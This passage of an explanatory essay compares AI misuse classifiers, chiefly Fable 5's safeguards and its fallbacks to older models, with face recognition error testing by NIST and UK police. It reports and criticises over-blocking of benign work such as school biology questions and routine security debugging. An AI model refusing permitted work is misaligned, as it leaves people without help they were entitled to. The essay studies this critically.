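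The mismatch could be much worse for agents, because a collection of chatbot conversations contains few sessions like the 300-turn runs discussed earlier. Anthropic's defensive test at least used traffic to its own models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, though people may send different work to Fable 5.1.

### What would an independent test need?

In biometrics, developers send their software to NIST, which runs it on its own computers with photos that the developers never see and so can't tune their software to. The tests don't measure how a system performs at a particular airport or police station, since NIST's photos differ from what those cameras record. But a buyer can compare 189 algorithms on the same searches.

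AI companies allow some outside testing. When Fable 5 returned to service, Anthropic reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. That supports the claim that the safeguards are hard to get past, but it doesn't show how often they flag harmless requests. Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that the new classifier does this more often during routine coding and debugging. A test like NIST's would have to measure both kinds of error at the same threshold, because a provider could otherwise get a perfect recall score by blocking everything.

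A common test would also need to account for differences in company policy. Anthropic deliberately blocks some dual-use work that another company might allow, and it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Under a single FPR, a stricter company would score worse because of its policy as well as its mistakes. The testers could instead sort requests into groups, such as clearly harmless, defensive, dual-use and prohibited, and report the block rate for each. Several experts should label each request independently, and the testers should report how often the experts disagreed.

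NIST tests face recognition software by itself, but testers couldn't always do that with misuse classifiers. Anthropic's probes, for example, don't work without the main model. OpenAI's biology safeguard has a different kind of first stage, a fast classifier that only determines whether content is about biology. The fairest comparison would therefore test each whole service and record what the user receives.

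Testers can do this through the interfaces that developers already use. According to Anthropic, when Fable 5's classifiers block a request there, the response includes a reason and a category. A tester can therefore separate classifier blocks from the model's own refusals. The cost is manageable for short exchanges. At Fable 5.2's launch prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 700,000 exchanges with 500 tokens each way would cost about $17,000. Long agent runs would cost far more, and collecting 700,000 realistic harmless requests would be harder than paying to run them.

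Keeping the test secret is a bigger problem. A tester who sends requests to a company's servers reveals them to the company, which may store them and could train its next classifier on them. Testers could either use each set of requests only once or run the test on a sealed copy of the service that sends no data back to the developers. The second is closer to what NIST does, but the company would have to hand over its model or let the testers control some of its computers.

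Error rates also depend on the classifier's version. An outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, warns that Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model, as it did with its biology safeguards in August 2026. Companies would need to number each classifier version and keep it unchanged during the test.

Even a good sealed test would not give the error rate on live traffic, because the test's mix of requests would be different. To measure that rate, auditors would need to work inside the company. They could label a random sample of flags without seeing the company's own labels, then calculate the FPR as described above. They could also add known examples of misuse to the traffic and count how many the classifier catches. This would measure recall under real operating conditions, but only for the kinds of misuse the auditors had thought of.

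## Who receives the false positives?

An auditor could measure a service's false positive rate perfectly and still not know which users receive the false positives. Face recognition researchers have studied this question closely, because operators search for some groups far more often than others and the software makes more mistakes on some faces than others.

### Two groups in one gallery

In NIST's group formula, a group's false positives depend on how often the operator searches for its members, how many of them are in the gallery, and how often they falsely match each other and members of other groups.

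Suppose a gallery holds 800,000 people from group A and 200,000 from group B. Two different members of A falsely match once in a billion comparisons, two different members of B once in 100 million, and a member of A and a member of B once in 10 billion. The FPIR for a member of A is then 800,000 × 1 in a billion plus 200,000 × 1 in 10 billion, or 0.082%. For a member of B it is 0.208%.

These are the expected results of a million searches for people who are not in the gallery:

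| B's share of the gallery | B's share of searches | False positives, A | False positives, B | B's share of false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 656 | 416 | 39% |
| 20% | 40% | 492 | 832 | 63% |
| 50% | 20% | 440 | 1,010 | 70% |
| 50% | 40% | 330 | 2,020 | 86% |

Every row uses the same software and threshold. Only the operator's choices about whom to enroll and whom to search for change, and they raise B's share of the false positives from 39% to 86%.

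If every pair of people had the same false match rate, everyone would face the same risk in a search, and each group would receive false positives in proportion to how often the operator searched for its members. NIST notes that researchers widely believe this to be true of fingerprints and irises. It also describes a case in which people falsely match only members of their own group, at the same rate in every group. Each group's risk is then proportional to its share of the gallery, so equal false match rates don't guarantee equal treatment. If young men made up 60% of a police gallery and older women 2%, a search for a young man would be 30 times as likely to return a false match as a search for an older woman.

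### What NIST has measured

In a 2019 study, Grother and colleagues tested 189 face recognition algorithms on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The photos came from four US government collections: mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. False positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while rates of missed matches usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

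In comparisons of good-quality application photos, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. In comparisons of mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men, and children and elderly people had more than middle-aged adults. Several algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training photos affect error rates, though the study did not investigate causes.

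These differences affect people because nearly all operators use one threshold for everyone. If the software tends to give higher similarity scores to pairs of different people from one group, more of those pairs will pass the threshold and be falsely matched. Grother and colleagues criticize academic studies that compare groups' miss rates at the same false positive rate, because this in effect gives each group its own threshold and hides the difference in false positives. It would be easy to make the same mistake with misuse classifiers by comparing recall in English and Hindi at an FPR of 0.05% in each language when the deployed system uses one threshold for both.

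Some one-to-many search algorithms, including one from Idemia, had no detectable differences in false positive rates between groups. They belong to the minority whose FPIR stays nearly flat as the gallery grows, and NIST explains that the score adjustment that keeps it flat also reduces these differences.

NIST still publishes results by group for one-to-one algorithms. Its *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025, divides people into 50 groups by sex, five age ranges and five regions of birth. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate (FMR) of 0.00003, then compares photos of different people from the same group. It publishes the lowest and highest group FMRs, the ratio between them, and measures of how widely the rates are spread. A buyer can therefore look up the group that an algorithm handles worst, which an average would not show.

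Better photos reduce missed matches, which can happen when poor lighting makes someone hard to recognize. They don't remove false positives, because two people with similar faces look alike even in a perfect photo. NIST warns that differences in false positive rates between groups will grow in one-to-many searches if the affected group is present in both the gallery and the searches.

Human review can also introduce differences in error rates between demographic groups. Some investigators using face recognition set the threshold to zero, so that every search returns perhaps 50 candidates for a person to examine. Differences in the software's false positive rate then no longer matter. But Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people are often poor at this task, and that their performance depends on their own demographic group and on that of the people in the photos.

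### People who get false matches repeatedly

People within a group differ as well. In 1998, George Doddington and his colleagues analyzed a NIST test of voice recognition and named four kinds of speakers after animals. Sheep are the majority, whom the software recognizes easily. Goats are those it often fails to recognize. Lambs are easy to imitate, so other people's voices tend to match theirs. Wolves have voices that tend to match other people's, whether or not they intend to deceive anyone.

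False positives cluster on lambs and wolves because the same resemblance causes an error each time. If a traveler's face closely resembles one on a border watchlist, the software is likely to flag that traveler on every trip. If the watchlist contains a lamb, many different travelers will match that one entry. Replacing its photo might prevent most of the false alerts.

The classes apply only loosely to misuse classifiers. A virologist is something like a wolf, since her harmless requests keep matching a category they don't belong to. A goat would be someone whose misuse the classifier keeps missing. The nearest thing to a lamb is a category so broad that many people's harmless requests fall into it. Narrowing such a category helps more people than an exemption for the virologist, which helps only her.

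### Which subjects did Fable 5 block?

Biology was one such category when Fable 5 launched in June 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, most of them science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity.

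Vals AI also scored the model in two ways, first letting Opus 4.8 answer the refused questions and then counting every refusal as a failure. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives both sets of scores:

| Test | With fallback | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The safeguards appear to have little effect on users in the overall index, but on the science questions Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. If both scores come from the same run, Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 38% of the science questions in Fable 5's place, so the classifiers must have flagged at least that many.

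The evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. It sometimes switched to Opus 4.8 partway through a task, after the classifiers flagged a science question as "cybersecurity or biology".

The benchmarks include requests that Anthropic meant to block, so these figures are not false positive rates. For someone who works in one of these subjects, they are still a better guide to the service than the average of under 5% of sessions.

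One individual ran a much smaller test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, with 120 multiple-choice questions from a public benchmark called MMLU. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43 of them. The intervals below are standard 95% intervals for samples of this size:

| Subject | Blocked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 78% to 100% |
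| Virology | 11 of 15 | 45% to 92% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 32% to 84% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 27% to 79% |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0% to 22% |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0% to 7.9% |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes. The difference between biology and the three unrelated subjects is far too large to be chance, but the test can't support finer comparisons. Its author emphasizes that the classifiers blocked school biology more often than virology, but if the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would still appear about 10% of the time. The test also used the first 15 questions in each subject instead of a random sample, so the intervals understate the real uncertainty.

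The FPR for the unrelated subjects may still have been high by the standards of a large service, because the upper limit of 7.9% is more than 150 times 0.05%. The overall figure of 36% mainly reflects the author's choice of subjects, and would have been much lower with more philosophy and less biology.

The computer security result seems to contradict the nearly 100% refusal rate that Vals AI found for cybersecurity. The most likely explanation is that MMLU asks for textbook knowledge, while Vals AI may have used more practical questions. Some security professionals did have trouble with simple requests. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, a head of research at IBM, saying that the model refused even to read a blog post. Security expert Matt Suiche found that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. These are anecdotes,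 and people who had no trouble had less reason to post about it.

### The August update

Anthropic achieved its 85% cut in biology fallbacks in August 2026 by retraining the classifier on a revised constitution. Staff had rewritten the constitution's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, with advice from experts inside and outside the company. Anthropic said the retrained classifier still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research.

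The update mainly helped people with everyday questions about lab results, symptoms, or biology coursework. It also gave healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks. Researchers with dual-use requests still got the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

An improvement like this can leave the remaining fallbacks more concentrated in one group of users. Suppose there were 1,000 biology fallbacks a day before the update, 870 for the general public and 130 for researchers. If the update removed 850, all from the public, 20 would remain for the public and 130 for researchers. The researchers' share would rise from 13% to 87%, even though they had the same number of fallbacks as before. These numbers are only an illustration, because Anthropic has not published a breakdown by user group with the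 85% figure.

Each fallback was also less of a loss to the user, because flagged requests now went to Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. By November, the safeguards made little difference on at least one science benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer restrictions and is for vetted organizations. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of research tasks for agents, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, and attributes such gaps to the safeguards. As with the Vals Index, the average difference could be small even if the difference for virologists were large.

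### Language and dialect

A harmless request can also resemble misuse because of how someone writes. The best-known evidence comes from older systems built for other purposes.

Sap and colleagues (2019) found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if their authors were African American. The bias came partly from the people who labeled the training data. Labelers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers drew their attention to its dialect. Labelers who misread a dialect can therefore teach the classifier to make a mistake and then mark the same mistake as correct when they check its flags.

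Software that tries to detect AI-written text had even higher error rates on non-native English writing. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays from an English exam for foreign students. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed 61% of the essays to AI, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. The detectors looked for predictable wording, which is also common among people who write with a limited vocabulary.

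Neither study tested a misuse classifier, so their error rates shouldn't be applied to one. There is no obvious reason a limited vocabulary would trigger a classifier that looks for instructions on making nerve agents. Language could still affect its errors in several ways. Anthropic trains its classifiers partly on machine-translated examples, which may not resemble how people write in those languages. It also trains them on rewritten jailbreaks, and since some jailbreaks use odd spelling or mix languages, a classifier could learn to treat those features as signs of misuse. Many languages also need more tokens than English to express the same thing, so a classifier that rechecks a response as it grows has more chances to make a mistake.

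None of the error rates quoted earlier for Anthropic's classifiers is specific to one language, and an average would reveal little about most languages. If 1% of harmless traffic were in Swahili, with an FPR of 1%, and all other traffic had an FPR of 0.04%, the overall rate would be just under 0.05%, but Swahili speakers would face 25 times the risk of a false positive that everyone else does. To detect this, a provider would have to measure each language separately. By Doddington's rule of 30, measuring an FPR of 0.05% would take about 60,000 harmless exchanges per language. A large provider could easily collect that many, but it would also need reviewers who know each language well enough to check the flags.

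The EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms and search engines to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated content moderation, broken down by each of the EU's 24 official languages. This is a useful precedent because it makes companies examine error rates in individual languages, which a global average would hide.

It would help less with misuse classifiers. The requirement covers content moderation on platforms and search engines, so an error rate for Polish posts doesn't measure how a chatbot handles chemistry questions in Polish. The official languages also leave out Arabic and Turkish, which millions of people in the EU speak. And a breakdown by language can't show differences within a language, so an error rate for English would combine native speakers with non-native speakers and speakers of different dialects. A provider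 could measure those differences by asking people from each group to write the same harmless question in their own words and comparing how often the classifier flags it.

### How much harm does a false positive do?

The harm from a false positive depends on what happens after the flag. If a classifier flags a student's question about natural selection and Opus 4.8 answers it instead of Fable 5, the student has probably lost very little. The loss is greater on difficult work. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 in the Claude Code tool passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those in which the safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8. The two sets of tasks may have differed in difficulty, so the switch may not explain the whole gap.

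Users may not notice a fallback either. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event instead of in the answer, so someone who didn't read the logs could have judged Fable 5 by Opus 4.8's work.

By default, developers who used Fable 5 through Anthropic's API got a refusal with no answer, and had to turn on the fallback themselves. In the small test with MMLU questions, blocked requests returned an error message that the request seemed to violate Anthropic's usage policy. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* warns that one such error can stop a larger job in which several agents work together. A false positive that would be a small annoyance in a chat can therefore end an hour of automated work.

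Losing an account is worse, because it takes away access for harmless purposes too. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but we can't tell from that total how many bans were mistakes. Appeals provide some evidence, but they are easy to misread. Suppose a provider bans a million accounts, 50,000 users appeal, and reviewers reverse 2,000 bans. That is 4% of appeals and 0.2% of bans. If only one in ten wrongly banned users appealed and the reviewers made no mistakes, 20,000 bans were wrong, or 2% of the total.

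The share of people who appeal probably differs between groups as well. Someone who reads little English may not understand the notice, and a company with a lawyer and an account manager is more likely to appeal than a student with a free account. A low reversal rate could therefore mean that mistakes are rare, or that the people wrongly flagged don't appeal.

False positives can do the most damage when a company reports the user to the authorities. In 2022, Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times on a San Francisco father who had photographed his young son's swollen genitals for a doctor. Google's software flagged the image, and Google closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and found that he had committed no crime, but Google did not restore the account. The case involved an image classifier on a storage service, so it can't be used to estimate how often AI providers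 make such mistakes. It does show that a company may keep its own penalty in place after the police clear a user.

Mistakes in face recognition can be just as serious. Grother and colleagues note that a false match in a search for passport fraud could lead to an accusation, detention or deportation. They add that no biometric application has ever had a formal limit on how much error rates may differ between groups, and suggest that any such limit should depend on the consequences of an error. For misuse classifiers, one might accept biologists getting fallbacks ten times as often as historians, but not losing their accounts ten times as often.

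### Who can get verified access?

Providers can reduce false positives for some of the people their classifiers flag most by verifying who they are and relaxing the safeguards for them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company expanded in October 2026, does this for security professionals. Unverified users can still use the generally available models to review code or look for vulnerabilities in their own software, but the classifiers may interrupt tasks such as malware analysis.

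The program has three tiers:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Can individuals apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported vulnerabilities | Yes, on a paid plan |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, developing exploits | No |
| Specialized Access | Authorized testing of critical infrastructure | No |

Applicants have to prove their identity, describe their security work and confirm that they meet security requirements. Anthropic aims to respond within seven business days. Independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters can apply for the first tier, so the program is open to some people without an employer.

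The exclusions are still substantial. A freelance penetration tester can't get Red Team Access as an individual, even with a client's written permission. Firms that use the model on customers' systems need separate approval for each service, and as of October, Anthropic was not yet reviewing applications for products that customers operate themselves. Anthropic may also turn down organizations because it can't verify what they do, because of the legal environment where they operate, or because they mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. For the highest tier, Anthropic reviews each organization together with the US government.

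Access can also depend on which software someone uses, because customers of other companies' coding tools can apply only if the tool supports the program. In *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user doing defensive work learned that the program was open to enterprise teams but not to people on individual plans.

Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists, which gives professionals access to some of its models with more permissive biology safeguards. OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program is narrower. It is for selected institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI, and the company considers their safety and security controls before granting access. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for researchers doing beneficial work.

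Institutional affiliation is reasonable to check because an institution can vouch for its staff and supervise them. But requiring it excludes people for reasons unrelated to the risk they pose. A graduate student may depend on a supervisor or university administrator to apply, while an amateur biologist or a scientist between jobs may have nobody to ask. Offers not directly connected to safeguards can have similar restrictions. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a subscription plan open only to principal investigators (heads of labs) or their equivalents, who can then add other lab members. The company's research credits, however, are open to any researcher.

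Verification can also lower the overall FPR without helping the people it leaves out. In the earlier example, 1% of users worked close to a forbidden subject and had an FPR of 4%, against 0.01% for everyone else. If a provider verified half of that group and reduced their FPR to 0.01%, the overall FPR would fall from 0.05% to 0.03%, but the other half would still have an FPR of 4%.

Many of the people whom classifiers wrongly flag will never apply for verified access. A teenager with a question about giraffes or a patient with a confusing lab result has no credentials to submit and no reason to think they need any. Only a more accurate classifier can help them, as Anthropic's did in August. The policy deliberately blocks a vaccine researcher's requests, so greater accuracy makes no difference to the researcher, and verified access may be the only way to use the full model.

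## How should the threshold be set?

A provider can't verify most of its users, so it has to choose a threshold for people it knows little about. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Suppose that a request with a certain score has a probability p of being misuse. If it is misuse, flagging it prevents an amount of harm H. If it is harmless, flagging it has a cost C. On average, a flag does more good than harm when:

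p × H > (1 − p) × C

The provider should flag a request when p, the probability that it is misuse, is above C / (C + H), where C is how bad it is to flag a harmless request and H is how bad it is to miss a case of misuse. If H is 99 times C, the threshold is a 1% chance of misuse.

The cost of a false flag depends on what the provider does in response. Suppose, using invented figures, that a needless fallback costs 10 cents, a wrongful ban costs the user $500, and either measure prevents $1,000 of harm if the request is misuse. The provider should then use the fallback whenever the chance of misuse is above about 1 in 10,000, but ban the account only when it is above 1 in 3. In the earlier example with one billion exchanges, the average flag had a 1.9% chance of being misuse, which is easily high enough to justify a fallback but far too low to justify a ban.

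H is hard to estimate for a real service because it is the harm that the flag prevents, which can be much less than the harm the user intends. A fallback prevents only the extra harm that the stronger model would have enabled. If an attacker can get the same help from another company's model, H is close to zero, however dangerous the request. A ban prevents only the harm that blocking individual requests would have missed, and the attacker may open another account.

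The rule also requires a probability of misuse, but a classifier's score only rises with that probability. To convert the score into a probability, the provider multiplies the odds of misuse in its traffic by the score's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the score is among misuse than among harmless exchanges. If 1 in 100,000 exchanges is misuse, a score with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 means the chance of misuse is about 1 in 100. If misuse becomes ten times rarer, the same score means a chance of about 1 in 1,000, so the provider should require a higher score before flagging an exchange.

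### Fixing the false positive rate first

Operators of biometric systems usually fix an acceptable false positive identification rate (FPIR) and take whatever miss rate results. With this method, an operator doesn't have to quantify harm or guess how common misuse is, and can set the threshold using only harmless examples, which are plentiful.

A fixed false positive rate (FPR) still implies a judgment about how harmful false positives are compared with missed misuse, even if nobody has made that judgment deliberately. Suppose the scores of harmless requests and of misuse follow bell curves of the same width, with averages five standard deviations apart. An FPR of 0.05% puts the threshold 3.29 standard deviations above the harmless average. This is 1.71 standard deviations below the misuse average, so the classifier catches 96% of misuse.

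In this model, a score t standard deviations above the harmless average has a likelihood ratio of e^(5t − 12.5), which is about 52 at the threshold. If 1 in 100,000 exchanges is misuse, a request that only just gets flagged has about a 1 in 1,920 chance of being misuse. A provider that chooses an FPR of 0.05% is therefore acting as if a missed case were about 1,920 times as bad as a false flag. That could be reasonable if a flag triggers a fallback, but hardly if it triggers a ban. The average flagged request is much more likely to be misuse, but moving the threshold affects only the borderline requests.

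Applying the invented prices to the same classifier gives two very different thresholds:

| Action | Minimum chance of misuse | FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 1 in 10,000 | 0.15% | 98% |
| Ban | 1 in 3 | 0.00016% | 63% |

Even the ban threshold would produce about 1,550 false flags a day on a service with one billion exchanges, which is a good reason to look at the whole account before banning anyone.

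### Holding the number of errors constant

A growing service may be tempted to limit the number of false positives instead of the rate, since complaints and review work both depend on the number. This becomes very expensive. Here is what happens to the classifier in the model if the provider allows only ten false positives a day:

| Exchanges per day | FPR allowed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.05% | 96% |
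| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 77% |
| 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 60% |
| 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 42% |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 27% |

In one billion exchanges, of which 10,000 are misuse, the limit flags about 500,000 fewer harmless requests than an FPR of 0.05% would. It also misses about 6,900 more cases of misuse, or one for every 73 harmless requests it avoids flagging. At the strictest threshold, the provider flags a request only if it is about 98% likely to be misuse. This makes sense only if a false flag is nearly 60 times as bad as a missed case, which is very hard to believe when a flag only triggers a fallback.

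Like precision, the best threshold doesn't depend on the volume of traffic. A provider should move it when the share of queries that are misuse changes, or when the consequences of a false flag or a missed case change. Volume can affect those consequences indirectly, for example if extra flags overwhelm a fixed number of reviewers.

Daugman's rule for iris recognition limits the total number of errors, but that was practical because he expected even a strict threshold to miss very few true matches.

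Misuse classifiers probably do worse than the bell curves suggest, because some harmless requests look so similar to misuse that they would score above even a strict threshold. Such a low FPR would also be hard to check, since by the rule of three, showing that it is below 1 in 100 million would take 300 million harmless exchanges with no false flags.

### The UK Police National Database

In 2024, UK police chiefs raised the threshold of a national face recognition system, then reversed the decision a month later. The system searches the Police National Database, which contains about 19 million custody photos. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police run about 25,000 searches a month with images from sources such as security cameras, phones and doorbells. A trained operator reviews the possible matches and gives an investigating officer any that seem right.

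The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, tested the software, which comes from the company Cognitec. For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), researchers used photos of 401 volunteers, most of them from agencies for actors and extras. The gallery contained about 180,000 images, nearly all of them custody photos, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. The researchers ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery and 3,914 for people who were not. With no threshold, the right person came first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. With a threshold, the results were:

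| Threshold | True matches found | FPIR, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women who were not in the gallery returned a false match about 10% of the time, compared with 0.4% for Black men. The test included only 60 Black women, so their true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 15%, but the gap between white people and the other two groups is far too large to be due to chance.

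A threshold of 0.90 removed the false positives but made a gap in the share of true matches found more visible. The software found 97.9% of true matches for Asian people, 91.3% for white people and 86.9% for Black people. But missed matches and false matches affect different people. A missed match leaves a suspect unidentified, which may be bad for the victim. A false match can draw an innocent person whose photo is in the database into an investigation.

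The 0.0% result also comes from a gallery about a hundred times smaller than the real one. Even if all 3,914 searches were independent, zero false matches would be compatible with an FPIR of up to 0.08%. Under the binomial model, that rate would rise to about 8% for 19 million images. The real rate may well be lower, because the real database probably has a larger share of white men than the test gallery, and false matches between white men are rare.

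In *Police* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the minister Sarah Jones said that the Home Office received the draft findings in March 2024 and that ministers heard about the bias that October. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, describes what happened in between, based on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council. Police chiefs learned of the problem in September 2024, and the council ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month. The council acknowledged in its documents that the higher threshold had significantly reduced the bias.

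In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the true matches. If the change had the same effect on police images, a 75% drop in searches with a possible match would mean that most of the lost leads were false. But the test photos were generally good, and a strict threshold removes more true matches when the images are poor stills from security cameras. The police could have settled this by checking how many of the lost leads had led to a confirmed identification, but the published accounts don't include that figure.

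The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use, but the Home Office says the operational setting finds the true match in over 99% of searches where there is one. In NPL's table, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

The forces' argument for a low threshold was reasonable, but it depends on officers actually rejecting false matches. If an officer rejects a false match within a few minutes, it does little harm, while a missed match could leave a serious crime unsolved. The decision rule then favors a low threshold. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests of Ethnic Minorities* (2026) summarizes an inspection published in November 2026, which found that some investigators didn't know that results were only intelligence and needed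 further checks. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. The council's documents recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, though nobody knows how many people the police questioned by mistake.

The forces also benefited from the extra leads, while other people bore much of the harm from false ones. They made the decision with little outside scrutiny. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had only just learned of the bias, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Some forces have clearer rules for live cameras. Biometric Update reports that South Wales Police can go below its usual threshold of 0.64 only with a full written rationale.

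CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), citing the same inspection, reports that UK police ran 291,341 searches of this kind in the year to March 2026, and that 74% returned at least one possible match. That is far above the 14% under the stricter threshold, if the inspectors counted matches in the same way as the police chiefs.

Better software could avoid most of this dilemma. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia, which found every true match and made no false ones for any group across a wide range of thresholds, according to Biometric Update. Those results also come from test images, so the police will still need to check how the algorithm performs on their own images. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (November 2026) announced plans for an independent watchdog.

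### Fable 5's safety margin

The UK police accepted more false positives to get more leads. Anthropic made a similar choice with the safety margin for Fable 5, but did so openly. The company's list of cybersecurity uses shows which requests the margin affects:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware development | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to legitimate users |
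| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, installing patches | Allow, though the margin catches some |

Anthropic says it would prefer to allow many of the benign uses it blocks. Blocking them creates a margin that reduces missed misuse and also helps against weak jailbreaks. If someone gets a request just past the classifier, the model will probably do something harmless anyway.

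Anthropic explains that, with the margin, a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The decision rule can produce the same policy. Suppose 1 in 1,000 cybersecurity requests is misuse, and the rule sets the threshold for a fallback at a 1 in 10,000 chance of misuse. The average cybersecurity request is ten times over that threshold, so the provider should let a request through only if it looks less than a tenth as likely to be misuse as the average one.

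Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, it intentionally blocked almost all biology questions. Its tests had shown the model could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help unavailable elsewhere, so it treated H as potentially catastrophic. Its classifiers also weren't yet good enough to separate dangerous biology questions from ordinary ones. Dianne Na Penn, a product head at Anthropic, acknowledged to Fortune (2026) that the model would block some benign requests at first.

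According to Anthropic, the alternative was to hold back the model for weeks or months until the safeguards improved. This argument is fairly strong, because a biologist whose questions went to Opus 4.8 was getting the same model as before the launch, and everyone else got a better one sooner. The update that removed most biology fallbacks arrived about two months after the launch, which is consistent with Anthropic's estimate.

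But this argument leaves out alternatives other than delaying the release. Anthropic could have launched with a somewhat narrower margin or arranged verified access for biologists first. It also had a commercial interest in releasing early. Once the model was out, delay was no longer an option, and Anthropic had to justify the wide margin against a narrower one.

### The security researchers' case

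Security researchers objected most strongly to the cybersecurity margin. Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities, makes their case in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. She argues that the danger comes from flaws in software, and that hiding them from a model's users doesn't remove them. Defenders find and fix these flaws through routine coding and debugging. Anthropic admitted that its classifiers flagged this work more often after it closed a loophole in June. Most organizations that need help will never qualify for the less restricted Mythos model.

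Attackers can also use other companies' models or open ones that anyone can download. After Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities, Anthropic found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same ones. In the one case where Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) reports that one group matched Fable's performance by combining several cheaper models.

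Moussouris also points to the 1990s, when the US treated strong encryption as a munition. Browsers and web services therefore shipped with weak encryption, which attackers exploited. She later helped renegotiate international controls on intrusion software. As first written, those controls would have required export licenses for sharing urgent information about attacks. She argues that in both cases, controls on a dual-use technology weakened the side they were supposed to protect.

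The threshold should depend on both the harm that blocking prevents and the harm it causes. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model to look for flaws in some code, and one is an attacker while the rest are defenders. If blocking the attacker prevents $10,000 of harm, and each blocked defender leaves flaws unfixed that cost $5 on average, blocking everyone prevents more harm than the roughly $5,000 it causes. Now suppose the attacker has a 90% chance of getting the same answer elsewhere. Blocking everyone then prevents only $1,000 of harm on average and still causes about $5,000, so the safeguard makes people less safe even though it stops every attacker who uses the model.

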